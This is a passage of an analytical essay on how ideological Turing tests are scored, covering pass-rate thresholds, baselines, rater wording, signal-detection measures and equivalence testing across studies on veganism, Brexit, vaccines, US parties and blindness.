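Non-vegans gave low ratings both to arguments by real non-vegans, which averaged 4.49, and to vegans' imitations, which averaged 4.46. As Brand and colleagues point out, the vegans' low pass rate under the absolute rule therefore reflects how non-vegans rate arguments in general. Without the ratings of real non-vegans' arguments as a baseline, the absolute rule would suggest that non-vegans understand vegans much better than vegans understand non-vegans.

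Under the relative rule, a non-vegan who neither agrees nor disagrees with an argument has, oddly, passed it. The result also depends heavily on rounding, which has nothing to do with how well anyone understood the other side. If the baseline had been 4.51 instead of 4.49, the threshold would have been 5, and the vegans' pass rate would have been between 32% and 71%. In the cheese example, it would fall from 80% to 50%.

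Rounding also makes topics hard to compare. Brand and colleagues report that about 71% of arguments passed on veganism, 64% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines, but the threshold was 5 for Brexit and 6 for vaccines, and under the absolute rule the Brexit writers did worse than the vaccine writers. Comparing the averages directly with the baselines is safer. Outsiders fell short by 0.03 and 0.19 points on veganism, by about a quarter of a point on Brexit, and by 0.57 and 0.75 points on vaccines. The two vaccine gaps are roughly one third and one half of a standard deviation. People seem to have been worst at stating the other side's reasons about vaccines, but the gaps are better evidence for this than the pass rates.

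### A figure that doesn't follow from the rule

The two vaccine baselines, 5.57 and 5.96, both round to 6, which is also the minimum rating under the absolute rule. The two rules are therefore identical for this topic, and each group of writers should have the same pass rate under both. Vaccine opponents pass at 54% under both rules, but vaccine supporters pass at 49% under one and 54% under the other. Those two figures can't both be right if the researchers applied the rule as they described it.

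They might have used a threshold of 5 for this group by mistake, but that doesn't fit well, because only 5% of the ratings would then be "somewhat agree". On Brexit, lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 added 18 and 22 percentage points.

A misprint is more likely, and the estimates from the statistical models are evidence of which number is wrong. For each topic, Brand and colleagues estimated how much the two sides differed in their chance of passing. On veganism, where both sides passed 71% of the time under the relative rule, the estimated range for the difference is −0.37 to 0.35, which is centred close to zero. On vaccines, it is −0.76 to 0.05 under the relative rule and −0.76 to 0.04 under the absolute rule. These two ranges are almost the same, as they should be if the two rules are identical. If both sides had passed 54% of the time, the ranges should also be centred near zero, but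 they are well below it. The correct figure for vaccine supporters is therefore probably 49% under both rules. The researchers have published their data and code, so anyone can check this by rerunning the calculation.

Even if the 54% figure should be 49%, there is still no clear evidence that one side was better than the other.

### How often do real proponents pass?

Brand and colleagues leave open whether 54% is good or bad, saying that one could see the pass rates as a surprising failure or a surprising success. Judging the figure requires the pass rate of the genuine arguments, which is missing. The relative rule uses real proponents to set the bar but applies it only to outsiders. Many of the proponents' own ratings must also fall below the bar, because it is close to their average.

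Non-vegans gave real non-vegan arguments an average rating of 4.49 (standard deviation 1.80) and the vegans' imitations an average of 4.46 (standard deviation 1.81). Two sets of ratings this similar probably have similar shares at 4 or above, so the real arguments probably also passed about 71% of the time. That would make the imitations' 71% close to a perfect score.

It would be better to apply the same threshold to genuine arguments and outsiders' arguments and report both pass rates. If genuine arguments pass 60% of the time and outsiders' arguments pass 54%, readers can see that the outsiders fell six percentage points short.

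Another option, which needs no threshold, is to measure how often a randomly chosen rating of an outsider's statement is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a genuine one, counting a tie as half. If outsiders do as well as real proponents, the result is 50%. For example, if the genuine ratings are 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2, and the outsiders' ratings are 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2, there are 25 possible pairs. The outsider's 6 beats three of the genuine ratings and ties with one, for 3.5. Each 5 beats two and ties with one, for 2.5 each. The 3 beats one, for 1, and the 2 ties with one, for 0.5. The total is 10 out of 25, or 40%. This measure fits the definition of the ideological Turing test quite closely, since proponents are supposed to accept an outsider's statement as readily as one of their own. It also doesn't jump when an average rating moves from 4.49 to 4.51.

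Both measures work much better for groups than for individuals. In this study, each writer's imitation of the other side received about 30 ratings, ten for each of three arguments. With a standard deviation of about 1.8, the average of 30 ratings could easily be off by a third of a point by chance, which is more than the shortfall on Brexit. A teacher who wanted to know whether one student could state the Leave case would need more arguments or raters.

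### When proponents like the other side's arguments just as much

The researchers also checked the test's assumption that people agree more with their own side's arguments than with the other side's. This held for vegans, who rated arguments for veganism 6 on average and arguments against it 2.27. But non-vegans rated both about equally, giving arguments for veganism an average of 4.55 and arguments against it 4.49.

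This is a serious problem for the non-vegan half of that topic. A vegan who misunderstood the instructions and argued *for* veganism in the box for non-vegans would on average have scored slightly above the genuine baseline, so the test wasn't measuring whether people had stated the non-vegan view faithfully.

This is probably because many non-vegans don't hold a view about veganism in the sense that vegans do. They eat what they grew up eating and may agree that farms treat animals badly. "Non-vegan" describes their diet and doesn't commit them to any set of reasons. The same could happen with any label that covers everyone who hasn't joined a movement, such as "non-socialist" or "non-religious".

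A researcher can check whether raters prefer their own side's arguments by including some arguments for the opposite view in every batch, as Brand and colleagues did. If the raters show no clear preference, their agreement with an outsider's argument is weak evidence that it states their view faithfully.

### Do people who pass think better of their opponents?

Before they wrote anything, the writers on veganism and Brexit rated people on the other side on whether they had good reasons and whether they were ignorant, unintelligent, irrational or immoral. Brand and colleagues predicted that people who passed would have a better opinion of their opponents, and they report finding this.

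The strength of the link between passing the test and disagreeing that opponents are immoral depends on the pass rule. On veganism, under the absolute rule, the researchers' model predicts that 70% of those who passed would disagree or strongly disagree that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative rule, the figures are 58% for those who passed and 56% for those who failed.

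Diet probably accounts for most of the first difference. Non-vegans passed the absolute rule more than twice as often as vegans did, so the writers who passed were mostly non-vegans. Many vegans think eating meat is wrong, while few non-vegans think avoiding it is wrong. Under the absolute rule, passing would therefore be linked to tolerance even if no individual vegan became more tolerant by understanding non-vegans better. On Brexit, where neither side had such an advantage, 38% of those who failed and 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant.

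A link of two or three percentage points may be real, but it's small, and the researchers note that causation could run in either direction. Someone who thinks well of her opponents may try harder to state their reasons, or someone who knows their reasons may come to think better of them.

The researchers found no sign that people passed more often if they spent more time reading about the topic or discussing it with people who disagreed with them, though they had expected both. They counted an effect as strong only if its 89% credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 89% probability according to the model, excluded zero. For people who often discussed vaccines with opponents, the interval runs from −0.62 to −0.03, so by that rule they were slightly less likely to pass. This is one estimate among several, and its interval only just excludes zero, so the result may be due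 to chance. People who often read about or debated veganism also did worse under the absolute rule, but vegans are more likely than other people to debate veganism, and they did badly under that rule for the reason already given.

Krugman's explanation of why liberals can state the other side's case was that they listen. These results are some evidence against that explanation, but they don't refute it. The writers reported their own habits, and someone can argue with vaccine sceptics every week without listening to them. Krugman was also talking about American liberals and conservatives, mostly educated ones, and about more than three short reasons. Still, he expected one side to be clearly better than the other, and neither side was on these three topics once the researchers took the baseline into account.

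### What the researchers changed before anyone read it

Some writers described their opponents in the third person, as in "they might be scared of needles". The researchers changed this to "I am scared of needles" so that raters couldn't tell that an outsider had written it. They also removed sarcasm and insults, which they say many of the arguments contained. For example, they changed "They are one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" to "I think I will become magnetic".

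Insults were edited out because they would have revealed who was speaking, and the raters were supposed to respond to the claim. The same edits would ruin a detection test, because raters look for these signs when they guess which writers are real partisans, as they did in the study behind Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*.

But the edited sentence is not quite what the writer wrote. Nobody who opposes vaccines would accept being called an idiot, and Rogers would have asked that writer to try again. The pass rates measure how well people can state the other side's reasons after someone else has removed the insults. People would presumably do worse without that editing, and the insults are also some evidence of how they see their opponents.

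The switch to the first person may have had the opposite effect. "They might be scared of needles" is a guess about what some people feel, and a correct one, but "I am scared of needles" is a claim about the person reading it. A woman who refused the vaccine because she distrusted the manufacturer, and who doesn't mind needles, could accept the first sentence as a reason some people have, but she couldn't honestly agree with the second. Her low rating would then count against a writer who hadn't said anything false. Real vaccine opponents also gave personal reasons, so the baseline accounts for some of this effect, but not all of it if outsiders' answers needed the edit more often.

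A researcher could avoid most of these problems by telling the writers to use the first person and leave out insults, and that people who hold the view will read the result. The researcher could return drafts that break the rules. If the researcher has to edit anything, a second group of raters could read the unedited versions to show how much difference the editing made.

### What "I agree" tells you

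The raters said how far they agreed or disagreed "with these statements as reasons for or against being vegan". Brand and colleagues chose this wording because they thought asking for agreement matched the question they had put to the writers, about what someone on that side might say. They didn't want raters to judge whether a reason was good, valid or true, because people hold their views for all sorts of reasons and the writers' task was to know those reasons.

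The two questions can get different answers, though, because people can agree with a reason that isn't theirs and disagree with a reason that others on their side give. For example, a vegan who used to love steak might have given up animal products because of how farms treat animals. The table shows how she might respond to three reasons for being vegan, depending on what the researcher asks her.

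| Question | "Raising cattle produces a lot of greenhouse gas." | "It's wrong to make animals suffer for food we don't need." | "I've never liked the taste of meat." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with this? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is this why you are vegan? | No | Yes | No |
| Do other vegans give this reason? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you wish you had put it that way? | No | No | No |

Whether they agree with the reconstruction is the easiest question for proponents to answer, and asking it works when they share most of their reasons. But a vegan may agree with a statement about greenhouse gas that many non-vegans also believe and that has nothing to do with why she became a vegan.

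Asking a proponent whether she would say *"This is my view"* comes closest to testing what a faithful reconstruction should achieve, since it concerns her own commitments. It is the right question when the target is one person, such as Kane, but it is rather strict for a group. A vegan who cares only about the climate would reject the sentence about suffering, even though a great many vegans would give that reason. The genuine baseline helps here too, because many vegans will also reject statements written by other real vegans.

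Asking raters whether "other people on my side would say this" lets them allow for differences within the group. But a vegan rater, for example, then has to guess what other vegans think, and people can be wrong about their own side. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003), in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, asked supporters and opponents of affirmative action about the politics of both camps. Partisans on each side greatly overestimated how liberal the supporters were and how conservative the opponents were, so they exaggerated their own camp's position as well as the other's.

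Dennett's version of endorsement is "I wish I had put it that way", which Brand and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. They don't test it, since a rater can agree with a sentence without admiring it. It would be a poor question for raters because it rewards steelmanning. All three sentences in the table are honest reasons that real vegans might write, and all three fail Dennett's standard, so the baseline for genuine statements would be close to zero.

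It is probably best to ask a group more than one question. Raters could first say whether a statement expresses their own view and, if it doesn't, whether it goes too far, doesn't go far enough or gives the wrong reason. A rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't show which of these is the problem. Asking raters only whether they agree is also more likely to expose overstatement than understatement. Almost every vegan will agree that animals can suffer, but a writer who stops there has said less than vegans believe. A later section covers writers who win approval by being vague or flattering.

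### Hawks, doves and "too extreme"

An experiment on the Vietnam War did record one of these reasons for rejection. Robyn Dawes, David Singer and Frank Lemons published it in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 1972, nearly forty years before Caplan named the ideological Turing test. Brand and colleagues, who believed they were the first to turn the idea into a formal measure, don't cite the experiment. The psychologist Clark McCauley describes it in the book *Stereotype Accuracy*, in a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib (2013).

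Dawes and his colleagues recruited students who supported the war (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves). Both groups wrote statements they thought the typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others they thought the typical dove would endorse. A second group of hawks then agreed or disagreed with the hawk statements, and a second group of doves did the same with the dove statements. The writers' instructions matched the raters' question better than in the British study, since the writers tried to predict what people would endorse and the raters said whether they endorsed it.

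Each side rejected more of the statements that its opponents had written, mostly because they were too extreme.

| Raters | Rejected as too extreme when opponents wrote them | Rejected as too extreme when their own side wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks, reading hawk statements | 16 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Doves, reading dove statements | 9 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The 16 were statements of the *hawk* position written by doves, and hawks said that they went too far. At least one reader of Caplan's post mistook them for statements of the doves' own position that hawks found extreme.

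The second column of numbers is the baseline, which shows how often each side rejected statements written by its own members. Hawks rejected 40% of the doves' attempts as too extreme, but they also rejected 27.5% of the statements that other hawks had written. The doves' excess is therefore 12.5 percentage points, and the 40% figure alone could make them seem to misunderstand hawks more than they did. For the hawks who wrote as doves, the excess is 2.5 points, or a single statement.

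McCauley concludes that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, while hawks had only a weak tendency to exaggerate how extreme doves were. The counts alone are weak evidence for this. If the statements are independent, a difference between 16 and 11 out of 40 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, even if doves wrote hawk statements exactly as well as hawks did. An analysis of the individual students' ratings might give a stronger result. One commenter on the post connected the experiment with Jonathan Haidt's claim that conservatives are better at guessing liberals' answers to questions about values than liberals are at guessing conservatives'. The experiment is weak evidence for that claim because it used only five statements about one war.

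The general tendency to exaggerate has better support. START (2012), a research consortium on terrorism at the University of Maryland, reviewed later studies on subjects including abortion, government budget cuts and the choice of books for English courses. Partisans thought they had nothing in common with their opponents, when their attitudes usually overlapped. Most of these studies asked people to estimate attitudes, not to write reasons. The British writers did fairly well at giving reasons, but both findings can be true, since a Remainer may know that Leavers care about sovereignty and still overestimate how much Leavers would sacrifice for it.

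Dawes and his colleagues offered two explanations for the exaggeration. People may overlook signs that their opponents are moderate or undecided because such information is harder to take in, or they may exaggerate because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. Caplan argued that a good ideological Turing test reverses that temptation, since a critic who has described a position accurately is more believable when he rejects it. That should help with people who exaggerate on purpose or half on purpose, but not with someone who sincerely believes that hawks want to bomb everything.

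Another commenter, Daniel Kuehn, suggested that outsiders might be accurately describing a somewhat different group. When he thinks of libertarians, he thinks of people who agree with Caplan's blog. The economist Greg Mankiw has also called himself a libertarian, and Kuehn thought Mankiw would find a description based on the blog too extreme. Similarly, the doves of 1972 may have been thinking of the hawks who argued with them in public, while the hawks who rated the statements included quieter supporters of the war. To distinguish this from a real misunderstanding, the researcher could tell the writers exactly how the raters were chosen, for example that they are students at the same university who ticked "support" when asked about the war. If the raters still find the doves' statements too extreme, it is harder to argue that the doves were thinking of someone else.

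## Testing whether proponents can spot the outsider

On Econlib, Caplan proposed a bet against Krugman. Caplan would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in the social sciences, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour before voting on which one was the outsider. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

With six people in the room, a reader who votes at random picks Caplan one time in six. If 120 readers vote and 20 of them pick him, he has passed as a liberal as well as the average real liberal in the room. If 60 pick him, readers have identified him as the outsider. The votes cast against the real liberals provide a baseline. The result is less clear if 30 readers pick Caplan and 40 pick a real liberal with unusual opinions, because Caplan would not have received the most votes but would still have received more than the 20 expected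 by chance.

The bet would also be hard to interpret. Suppose more voters spot Krugman than spot Caplan. Krugman may know less about libertarians than Caplan knows about liberals, or the libertarian readers may have asked better questions. Adding voters wouldn't help much, because they would all be watching the same conversation, and if Caplan made one bad slip during the hour, all 120 readers would see it.

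One commenter thought the main obstacle to such a test was finding a dozen leading economists willing to risk the embarrassment. Bloggers tried something easier by publishing imitations under their own names. Caplan wrote as a conservative, and the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin wrote as a liberal. A commenter on Econlib (2011) objected that these weren't Turing tests, since everybody knew who had written them. Somin reported in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), on The Volokh Conspiracy, that more readers thought his imitation had failed than thought it had succeeded. He believed this was partly because they knew he was a libertarian and were therefore wary. He may have been right, but checking would require showing the same text to readers who don't know who wrote it.

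### The Imitation Game

Sociologists had already been running a similar test for several years. Harry Collins began developing it in 1996, and he and Robert Evans, his colleague at Cardiff University, got their first successful results in the mid-2000s. They call it the Imitation Game, after the parlour game that inspired Turing. In that game, a man pretends to be a woman, and a judge has to work out which of two hidden players is the woman.

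*The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic version, in which three players communicate in writing. The judge and one other player belong to the same group, and the third player pretends to belong to it. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight in about an hour, and then says who the pretender is. The researchers tell judges to go by how well each player understands the group's way of life rather than look for signs of lying.

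Collins and Evans wanted to measure *interactional expertise*, their term for fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. Collins isn't a physicist, but he had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

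The team's measure of success is the *pass rate*:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses

"All guesses" includes "don't know" answers. If judges make 60 right guesses and 20 wrong ones, and say "don't know" 20 times, the pass rate is 1 − (60 − 20)/100, or 60%. The subtracted fraction, 0.4 here, is the *identification ratio*. It is 1 when judges are always right and 0 when they are right and wrong equally often. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), the project's web page, says the team planned many extra games in Cardiff to find out how large a sample they needed for this ratio to stay stable.

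On this scale, judges who guess right half the time produce a pass rate of 100%. If nobody says "don't know", a pass rate of 50% means that judges were right three times out of four. The rate can also go above 100%. Collins's seven undecided judges and two mistaken ones would give him 122%.

Cautious judges can also make pretenders look better. Collins and colleagues point out that "don't know" answers leave the pass rate unchanged if they replace equal numbers of right and wrong guesses. But if 60 of 100 judges guess right and 40 guess wrong, the pass rate is 80%. If half of each group had said "don't know" instead, those answers would have replaced 30 right guesses and only 20 wrong ones. The pass rate would then be 90%, although the judges who guessed were right just as often.

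In the team's most striking result, blind people who pretended to be sighted had a pass rate of 86%, compared with 13% for sighted people who pretended to be blind. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the team's account of an experiment in which judges could not tell colour-blind people from people who see colours. Collins and Evans explain both results by immersion. Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk about seeing, but most sighted people seldom hear blind people talk about being blind.

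A commenter under Caplan's original post had guessed at something like this. He was an American Jew who was sure he could pretend to be a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pretend to be Jewish. Caplan makes the same kind of argument about Princeton, where a libertarian has to listen to a lot of economists who aren't libertarians. The experiments with blind people make the mechanism more believable, but they don't show whether it gives libertarians much of an advantage over someone like Krugman, who also argues with his opponents for a living.

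How hard it is to pass also depends on the group being imitated. In *Groups and Individuals* (2019), Evans, Collins and colleagues distinguish groups by how much contact outsiders have with them and how much their members vary. Varied groups are easier to imitate because many answers sound plausible, whereas a pretender in a uniform group has to know the one answer that all its members would give. Men and women meet constantly and vary a great deal, so the team expected them to imitate each other well.

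Proponents spotted the outsider until the researchers changed who set the questions. In games at the University of Granada, individual students set some of the questions, and small groups set others after discussing them. New judges, working alone, then read the answers.

| Who set the questions and gave the genuine answers | Pass rate of men imitating women | Pass rate of women imitating men |
|---|---|---|
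| Individuals | 68% | 84% |
| Groups | 36% | 57% |
| Groups, six months later | 41% | 60% |

The men and women who imitated each other answered alone in both the second and third rows, but they faced harder questions, because groups weed out questions that anyone could answer. The groups also wrote the genuine answers together, which would have removed some odd ones that judges might have mistaken for a pretender's. A pass rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the people answering them, and 84% on easy questions may be a worse performance than 60% on hard ones.

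### A hundred words on being a Republican

Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols replaced the conversation with a written statement so they could test many more people. Mastroianni describes the study on his blog, Experimental History. In 2019 they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each wrote at least 100 words continuing either "I'm a REPUBLICAN because…" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because…". The researchers assigned the party at random, so about half the writers were telling the truth and half were pretending. Writers knew that other people would try to catch them lying, and they earned a bonus if they convinced a majority.

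Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and marked them REAL or FAKE. They knew how the researchers had collected the statements, and could earn up to $4 for correct answers.

Readers did about as well as chance. Democrats couldn't tell real Democrats from Republicans posing as Democrats, and Republicans were no better at spotting Democrats posing as Republicans. More surprisingly, readers were no better at judging their own party's statements than the other party's. Their confidence didn't predict their accuracy either. They felt surer when they thought a statement was real, whether or not it was.

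Readers rated fake Republicans as just as Republican as real ones, and fake Democrats as just as Democratic, so the imitators were neither half-hearted nor overdoing it. Writers with strong party loyalties were as good at pretending as moderates. The researchers also asked about the politics of the people around each participant, since a Democrat with Republican relatives might have heard more Republican arguments. None of these background differences changed performance by more than five percentage points. This is some evidence against the immersion explanation, at least for American parties, though perhaps everyone in the United States has already heard enough about both parties to imitate them.

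Mastroianni's conclusion that each side seems to understand the other about as well as it understands itself goes further than his result. As he says, everybody knows which party supports abortion rights and which wants less immigration. A writer can fill 100 words with such positions without knowing why anybody holds them, or which of them a Republican would give up first. One reader of the post pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", so nobody can tell from that sentence who wrote it, and asked why a paragraph should be very different. The study does show that most of these imitators avoided the caricatures that partisans are supposed to believe in, and knew enough to sound like ordinary supporters of the other party. It doesn't show whether they could have kept this up under questioning.

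The researchers also wondered whether real and fake statements differed at all. Nichols tried several statistical methods, most of which did no better than the readers. A modified lasso regression, which keeps only the most useful features of a text, was right about 70% of the time. In November 2024 Mastroianni added that Nichols had done better by combining the regression with BERT, an early language model, though the result was far from perfect.

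So the fakes left traces that readers missed. But the traces may have had little to do with politics. Someone who tried an online version of the test said that he had recognised one real statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local story. A model can learn to use such clues from statements that someone has already labelled real or fake, and the readers had no labelled examples to learn from. (A later section considers a trained detector as a source of reward.)

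In May 2024 the researchers gave 48 of the statements to the paid version of ChatGPT, which Mastroianni believes was GPT-4 at the time. It labelled even more of them real than people did, including one that was plainly sarcastic. The result is now only of historical interest, because the trial was tiny and OpenAI has replaced the model many times since.

### The argument over ObamaCare

Mike Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022) seems to show the opposite. Yeomans asked Americans on both sides of the health care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 health insurance law. He paid them for doing well and used language-processing software to compare the imitations with genuine arguments. Partisans had only a limited ability to describe the other side's case. People who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not their opponents'.

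Mastroianni suggests that the topic may explain part of the difference. Somebody who wants to sound like a Democrat can choose from dozens of issues and talk about the ones they know, while defending ObamaCare requires knowing why people like that law in particular. He suggests the task as another possible reason, since he and his colleagues asked for a whole statement.

Yeomans's task also required writers to know how common each argument about ObamaCare is. A writer posing as a Republican only has to sound like one of the many kinds that exist, so "I'm a Republican because my father was" is a believable answer even if few Republicans would give it. That answer would be wrong if the researcher had asked for the *most common* arguments.

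Yeomans and Mastroianni's team both found that partisans were poor at distinguishing genuine arguments from imitations, and both had software that could detect differences the readers missed. The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. I suspect their conclusions differ mainly because they judge the imitations by different standards. When readers can't find the impostor, Mastroianni counts that as a success for the writers. Yeomans treats it as a second sign, alongside the differences the software found, that people don't know what their opponents think.

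The studies disagree about how extreme imitations are. Yeomans found that they were generally less extreme than genuine arguments, while the fake Democrats and Republicans seemed as partisan as the real ones. In the Vietnam experiment, hawks rejected many of the doves' imitations as too extreme. A writer could make both errors at once by attributing an extreme policy to the other side but defending it half-heartedly, because it is hard to sound angry about something that doesn't make you angry. I don't know of any study that has separated the two errors.

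### Trusting readers and suspicious readers

Mastroianni's readers said REAL too often. This makes it risky to judge imitators by how many readers they fool, because the number depends on how trusting the readers are. Psychologists deal with this by measuring *sensitivity*, how well a reader tells real statements from fakes, separately from *response bias*, how inclined the reader is to give one answer whatever the statement.

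Three hypothetical readers each judge 100 genuine statements and 100 imitations. Calling a genuine statement real is a *hit*, and calling an imitation real is a *false alarm*.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Suspicious | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60% | 0.59 | +0.55 |
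| Guessing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% | 0 | −0.52 |

To calculate these figures, first convert each rate into a position on the bell curve, which statisticians write as *z*. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84. Rates below 50% are negative, so 20% becomes −0.84. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the trusting reader, d′ ("d-prime") is 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59, and c is minus half of 0.84 + 0.25, or −0.55. A d′ of zero means that the reader can't tell the two kinds of statement apart. A negative c means that the reader leans towards "real". (Some researchers reverse the sign of c. On Experimental History, a positive score means that readers said REAL too often.)

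The imitators fooled the trusting reader 60% of the time and the suspicious reader 20% of the time. But the two readers were equally good at telling real statements from fakes, and differed only in how much evidence they needed to call a statement real. If Caplan faced readers like the trusting one and Krugman faced readers like the suspicious one, Caplan would win his bet without understanding his opponents any better than Krugman did. The guessing reader accepted 70% of the fakes and 70% of the genuine statements, so he wasn't telling them apart.

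A reader who calls every genuine statement real has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. This will happen often if each reader sees only 16 statements of several kinds. To avoid this problem, researchers can add half a statement to each count before dividing, or fit one statistical model to all the readers' answers.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, took the second approach. They asked eight blind people and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a busy road, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. 221 judges read or heard all 32 descriptions, one at a time, and decided whether each was genuine. The judges included blind people, sighted people who seldom met blind people, and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around.

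| Judges | Sighted people imitating blind people, d′ | Blind people imitating sighted people, d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Each group was best at catching people who pretended to belong to it. We would hope for this result in an ideological Turing test, because proponents are the judges. Mastroianni's partisans had no such advantage. Perhaps blind people learn things about crossing roads that outsiders don't know, whereas most of what Republicans learn about Republicanism from being Republican also appears in the news.

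Even here, judges may have used clues that had little to do with understanding. Blind people's descriptions averaged 338 words, and sighted people's imitations averaged 184. A judge could have done fairly well by picking the longer descriptions, though length may partly reflect knowledge, since a blind person has more to say about listening to traffic.

### What a score near chance can prove

Arsal and colleagues predicted that blind judges would be unable to tell blind pretenders from sighted people. The judges had a d′ of 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.08 to 0.57. Because the interval included zero, the researchers took the result as evidence that the judges performed at chance.

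It's weak evidence for that, because the interval also includes 0.40 and 0.44, two scores in the table above that the same researchers counted as better than chance. At 0.57, the top of the interval, an unbiased judge would be right about 61% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from no ability to a moderate one.

This matters more for ideological Turing tests than for most experiments, because the outsider passes when the researcher *fails* to find a difference. With only ten readers, almost everybody would pass. Collins and his colleagues had a similar problem when they compared straight men who pretended to be gay in Cardiff and in Wrocław, Poland. They expected a higher pass rate in Cardiff. The rates were 65% in Cardiff and 58% in Wrocław, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they described the two groups' ability as apparently comparable. By their own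 rule of thumb, though, a difference has to be about 10 to 15 percentage points to be significant with 200 dialogues, so they would probably have missed a true difference of seven points.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting the data, the researcher decides what size of difference is too small to matter. Suppose she chooses a d′ between −0.2 and 0.2, which means that an unbiased reader is right 46% to 54% of the time. The outsiders pass only if the whole confidence interval falls inside those limits. Researchers usually use a 90% interval, which amounts to a 5% test at each limit. The blind judges' 90% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.52, so the outsiders would not pass. They couldn't have passed even if d′ had been exactly zero, because the interval would still have been too wide.

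She should also work out in advance how many judgements she needs. Suppose readers choose between two answers and really are guessing, and she wants an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is within some margin of 50%. The number of independent judgements she needs is roughly

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ margin²

A margin of ten percentage points requires about 210 judgements, five points about 860, and two and a half points over 3,400, since halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

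Judgements are rarely independent, however. In the 2019 study, 746 readers each judged 16 statements, making almost 12,000 judgements, but only about half would have been of statements in the name of the reader's own party. About 13 readers judged each statement. If one fake contained an obvious blunder, all 13 might catch it, but the researchers would have learned about only one bad statement. The study is still large enough that readers are very unlikely to have had a big advantage that the researchers missed. The data are public, so somebody could run an equivalence test that allows for the repetition. Such a test wouldn't help with the chat room, because even a thousand voters would have watched only one outsider.

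A researcher should also check that her readers can spot an obvious imitation. If they are tired or just clicking through, they will score at chance even against terrible ones. She could mix in some deliberately bad imitations, such as a Republican who says he wants to give every toddler a machine gun. If readers accept those too, their failure to spot the better imitations is not evidence that those imitations are faithful.

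### More convincing than the real thing

Jones and Bergen (2026) used a check of this kind in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Their judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The machines included recent language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges took ELIZA for the human in only 23% of games, so they could spot a bad imitation.

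Judges took GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, for the human in 73% of games. A score of 50% would have meant that they couldn't tell the difference. On Collins and Evans's scale, this is a pass rate of 146%. The model achieved this score when the researchers told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they told it only to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background information, its score fell to 36%.

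Jones and Bergen explain that judges can compare a player only with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A model can fit that idea better than a particular person does, and so seem more human. Some judges even chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

A person who really holds a view can also be mistaken for an outsider. In a comment on Caplan's original post, the economist David Friedman recalled that in 1964, when he was a student at Harvard, a friendly stranger asked him how he could support Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. Friedman defended Goldwater's position on one issue after another with arguments that the stranger had never heard. He didn't fit the stranger's idea of a Goldwater supporter, and the stranger finally asked, rather tentatively, whether he was defending these positions as a joke.

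That stranger was an outsider, and proponents should know their own side better. But they can get it wrong, like the partisans who exaggerated how extreme their own camp was about affirmative action. In a detection test, liberals might read one statement by a real liberal who hunts, goes to church and thinks taxes are too high, and another by a conservative who has combined every opinion liberals are known for. Many of them would probably pick the conservative as the liberal because he has learned the stereotype well, even though very few liberals may fit all of it.

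An outsider who does better than the genuine baseline hasn't necessarily stated the view more faithfully than real proponents do. He may have written what the judges expected to read. A researcher can look into this by asking judges for their reasons. In Jones and Bergen's games, 27% of the reasons concerned linguistic style, such as a typo, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. If liberals say that a statement sounded real because it was angry and badly spelled, they have judged how it was written and may have ignored the view it expressed.

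### Written statements and live questions

Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, joined the Ku Klux Klan in 1978 by talking to its members on the phone and sending a white colleague to meet them in person. Experimental History describes this as an early ideological Turing test. Stallworth had to respond to whatever the Klansmen said next, over many conversations, and by the end the local chapter wanted to put him in charge. By contrast, someone who writes 100 words about why he is a Republican can choose what to mention and leave out anything he isn't sure about.

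Live questions take that choice away. A rail supporter might ask everyone in the chat room, "Would you still want the new line if it went through the wood behind your house?" Another supporter may never have considered this, but she knows roughly what she would give up for a railway. An outsider who has memorised the usual points about traffic and pollution would have to guess. If his answer seems extreme, the questioner can ask whether he means it.

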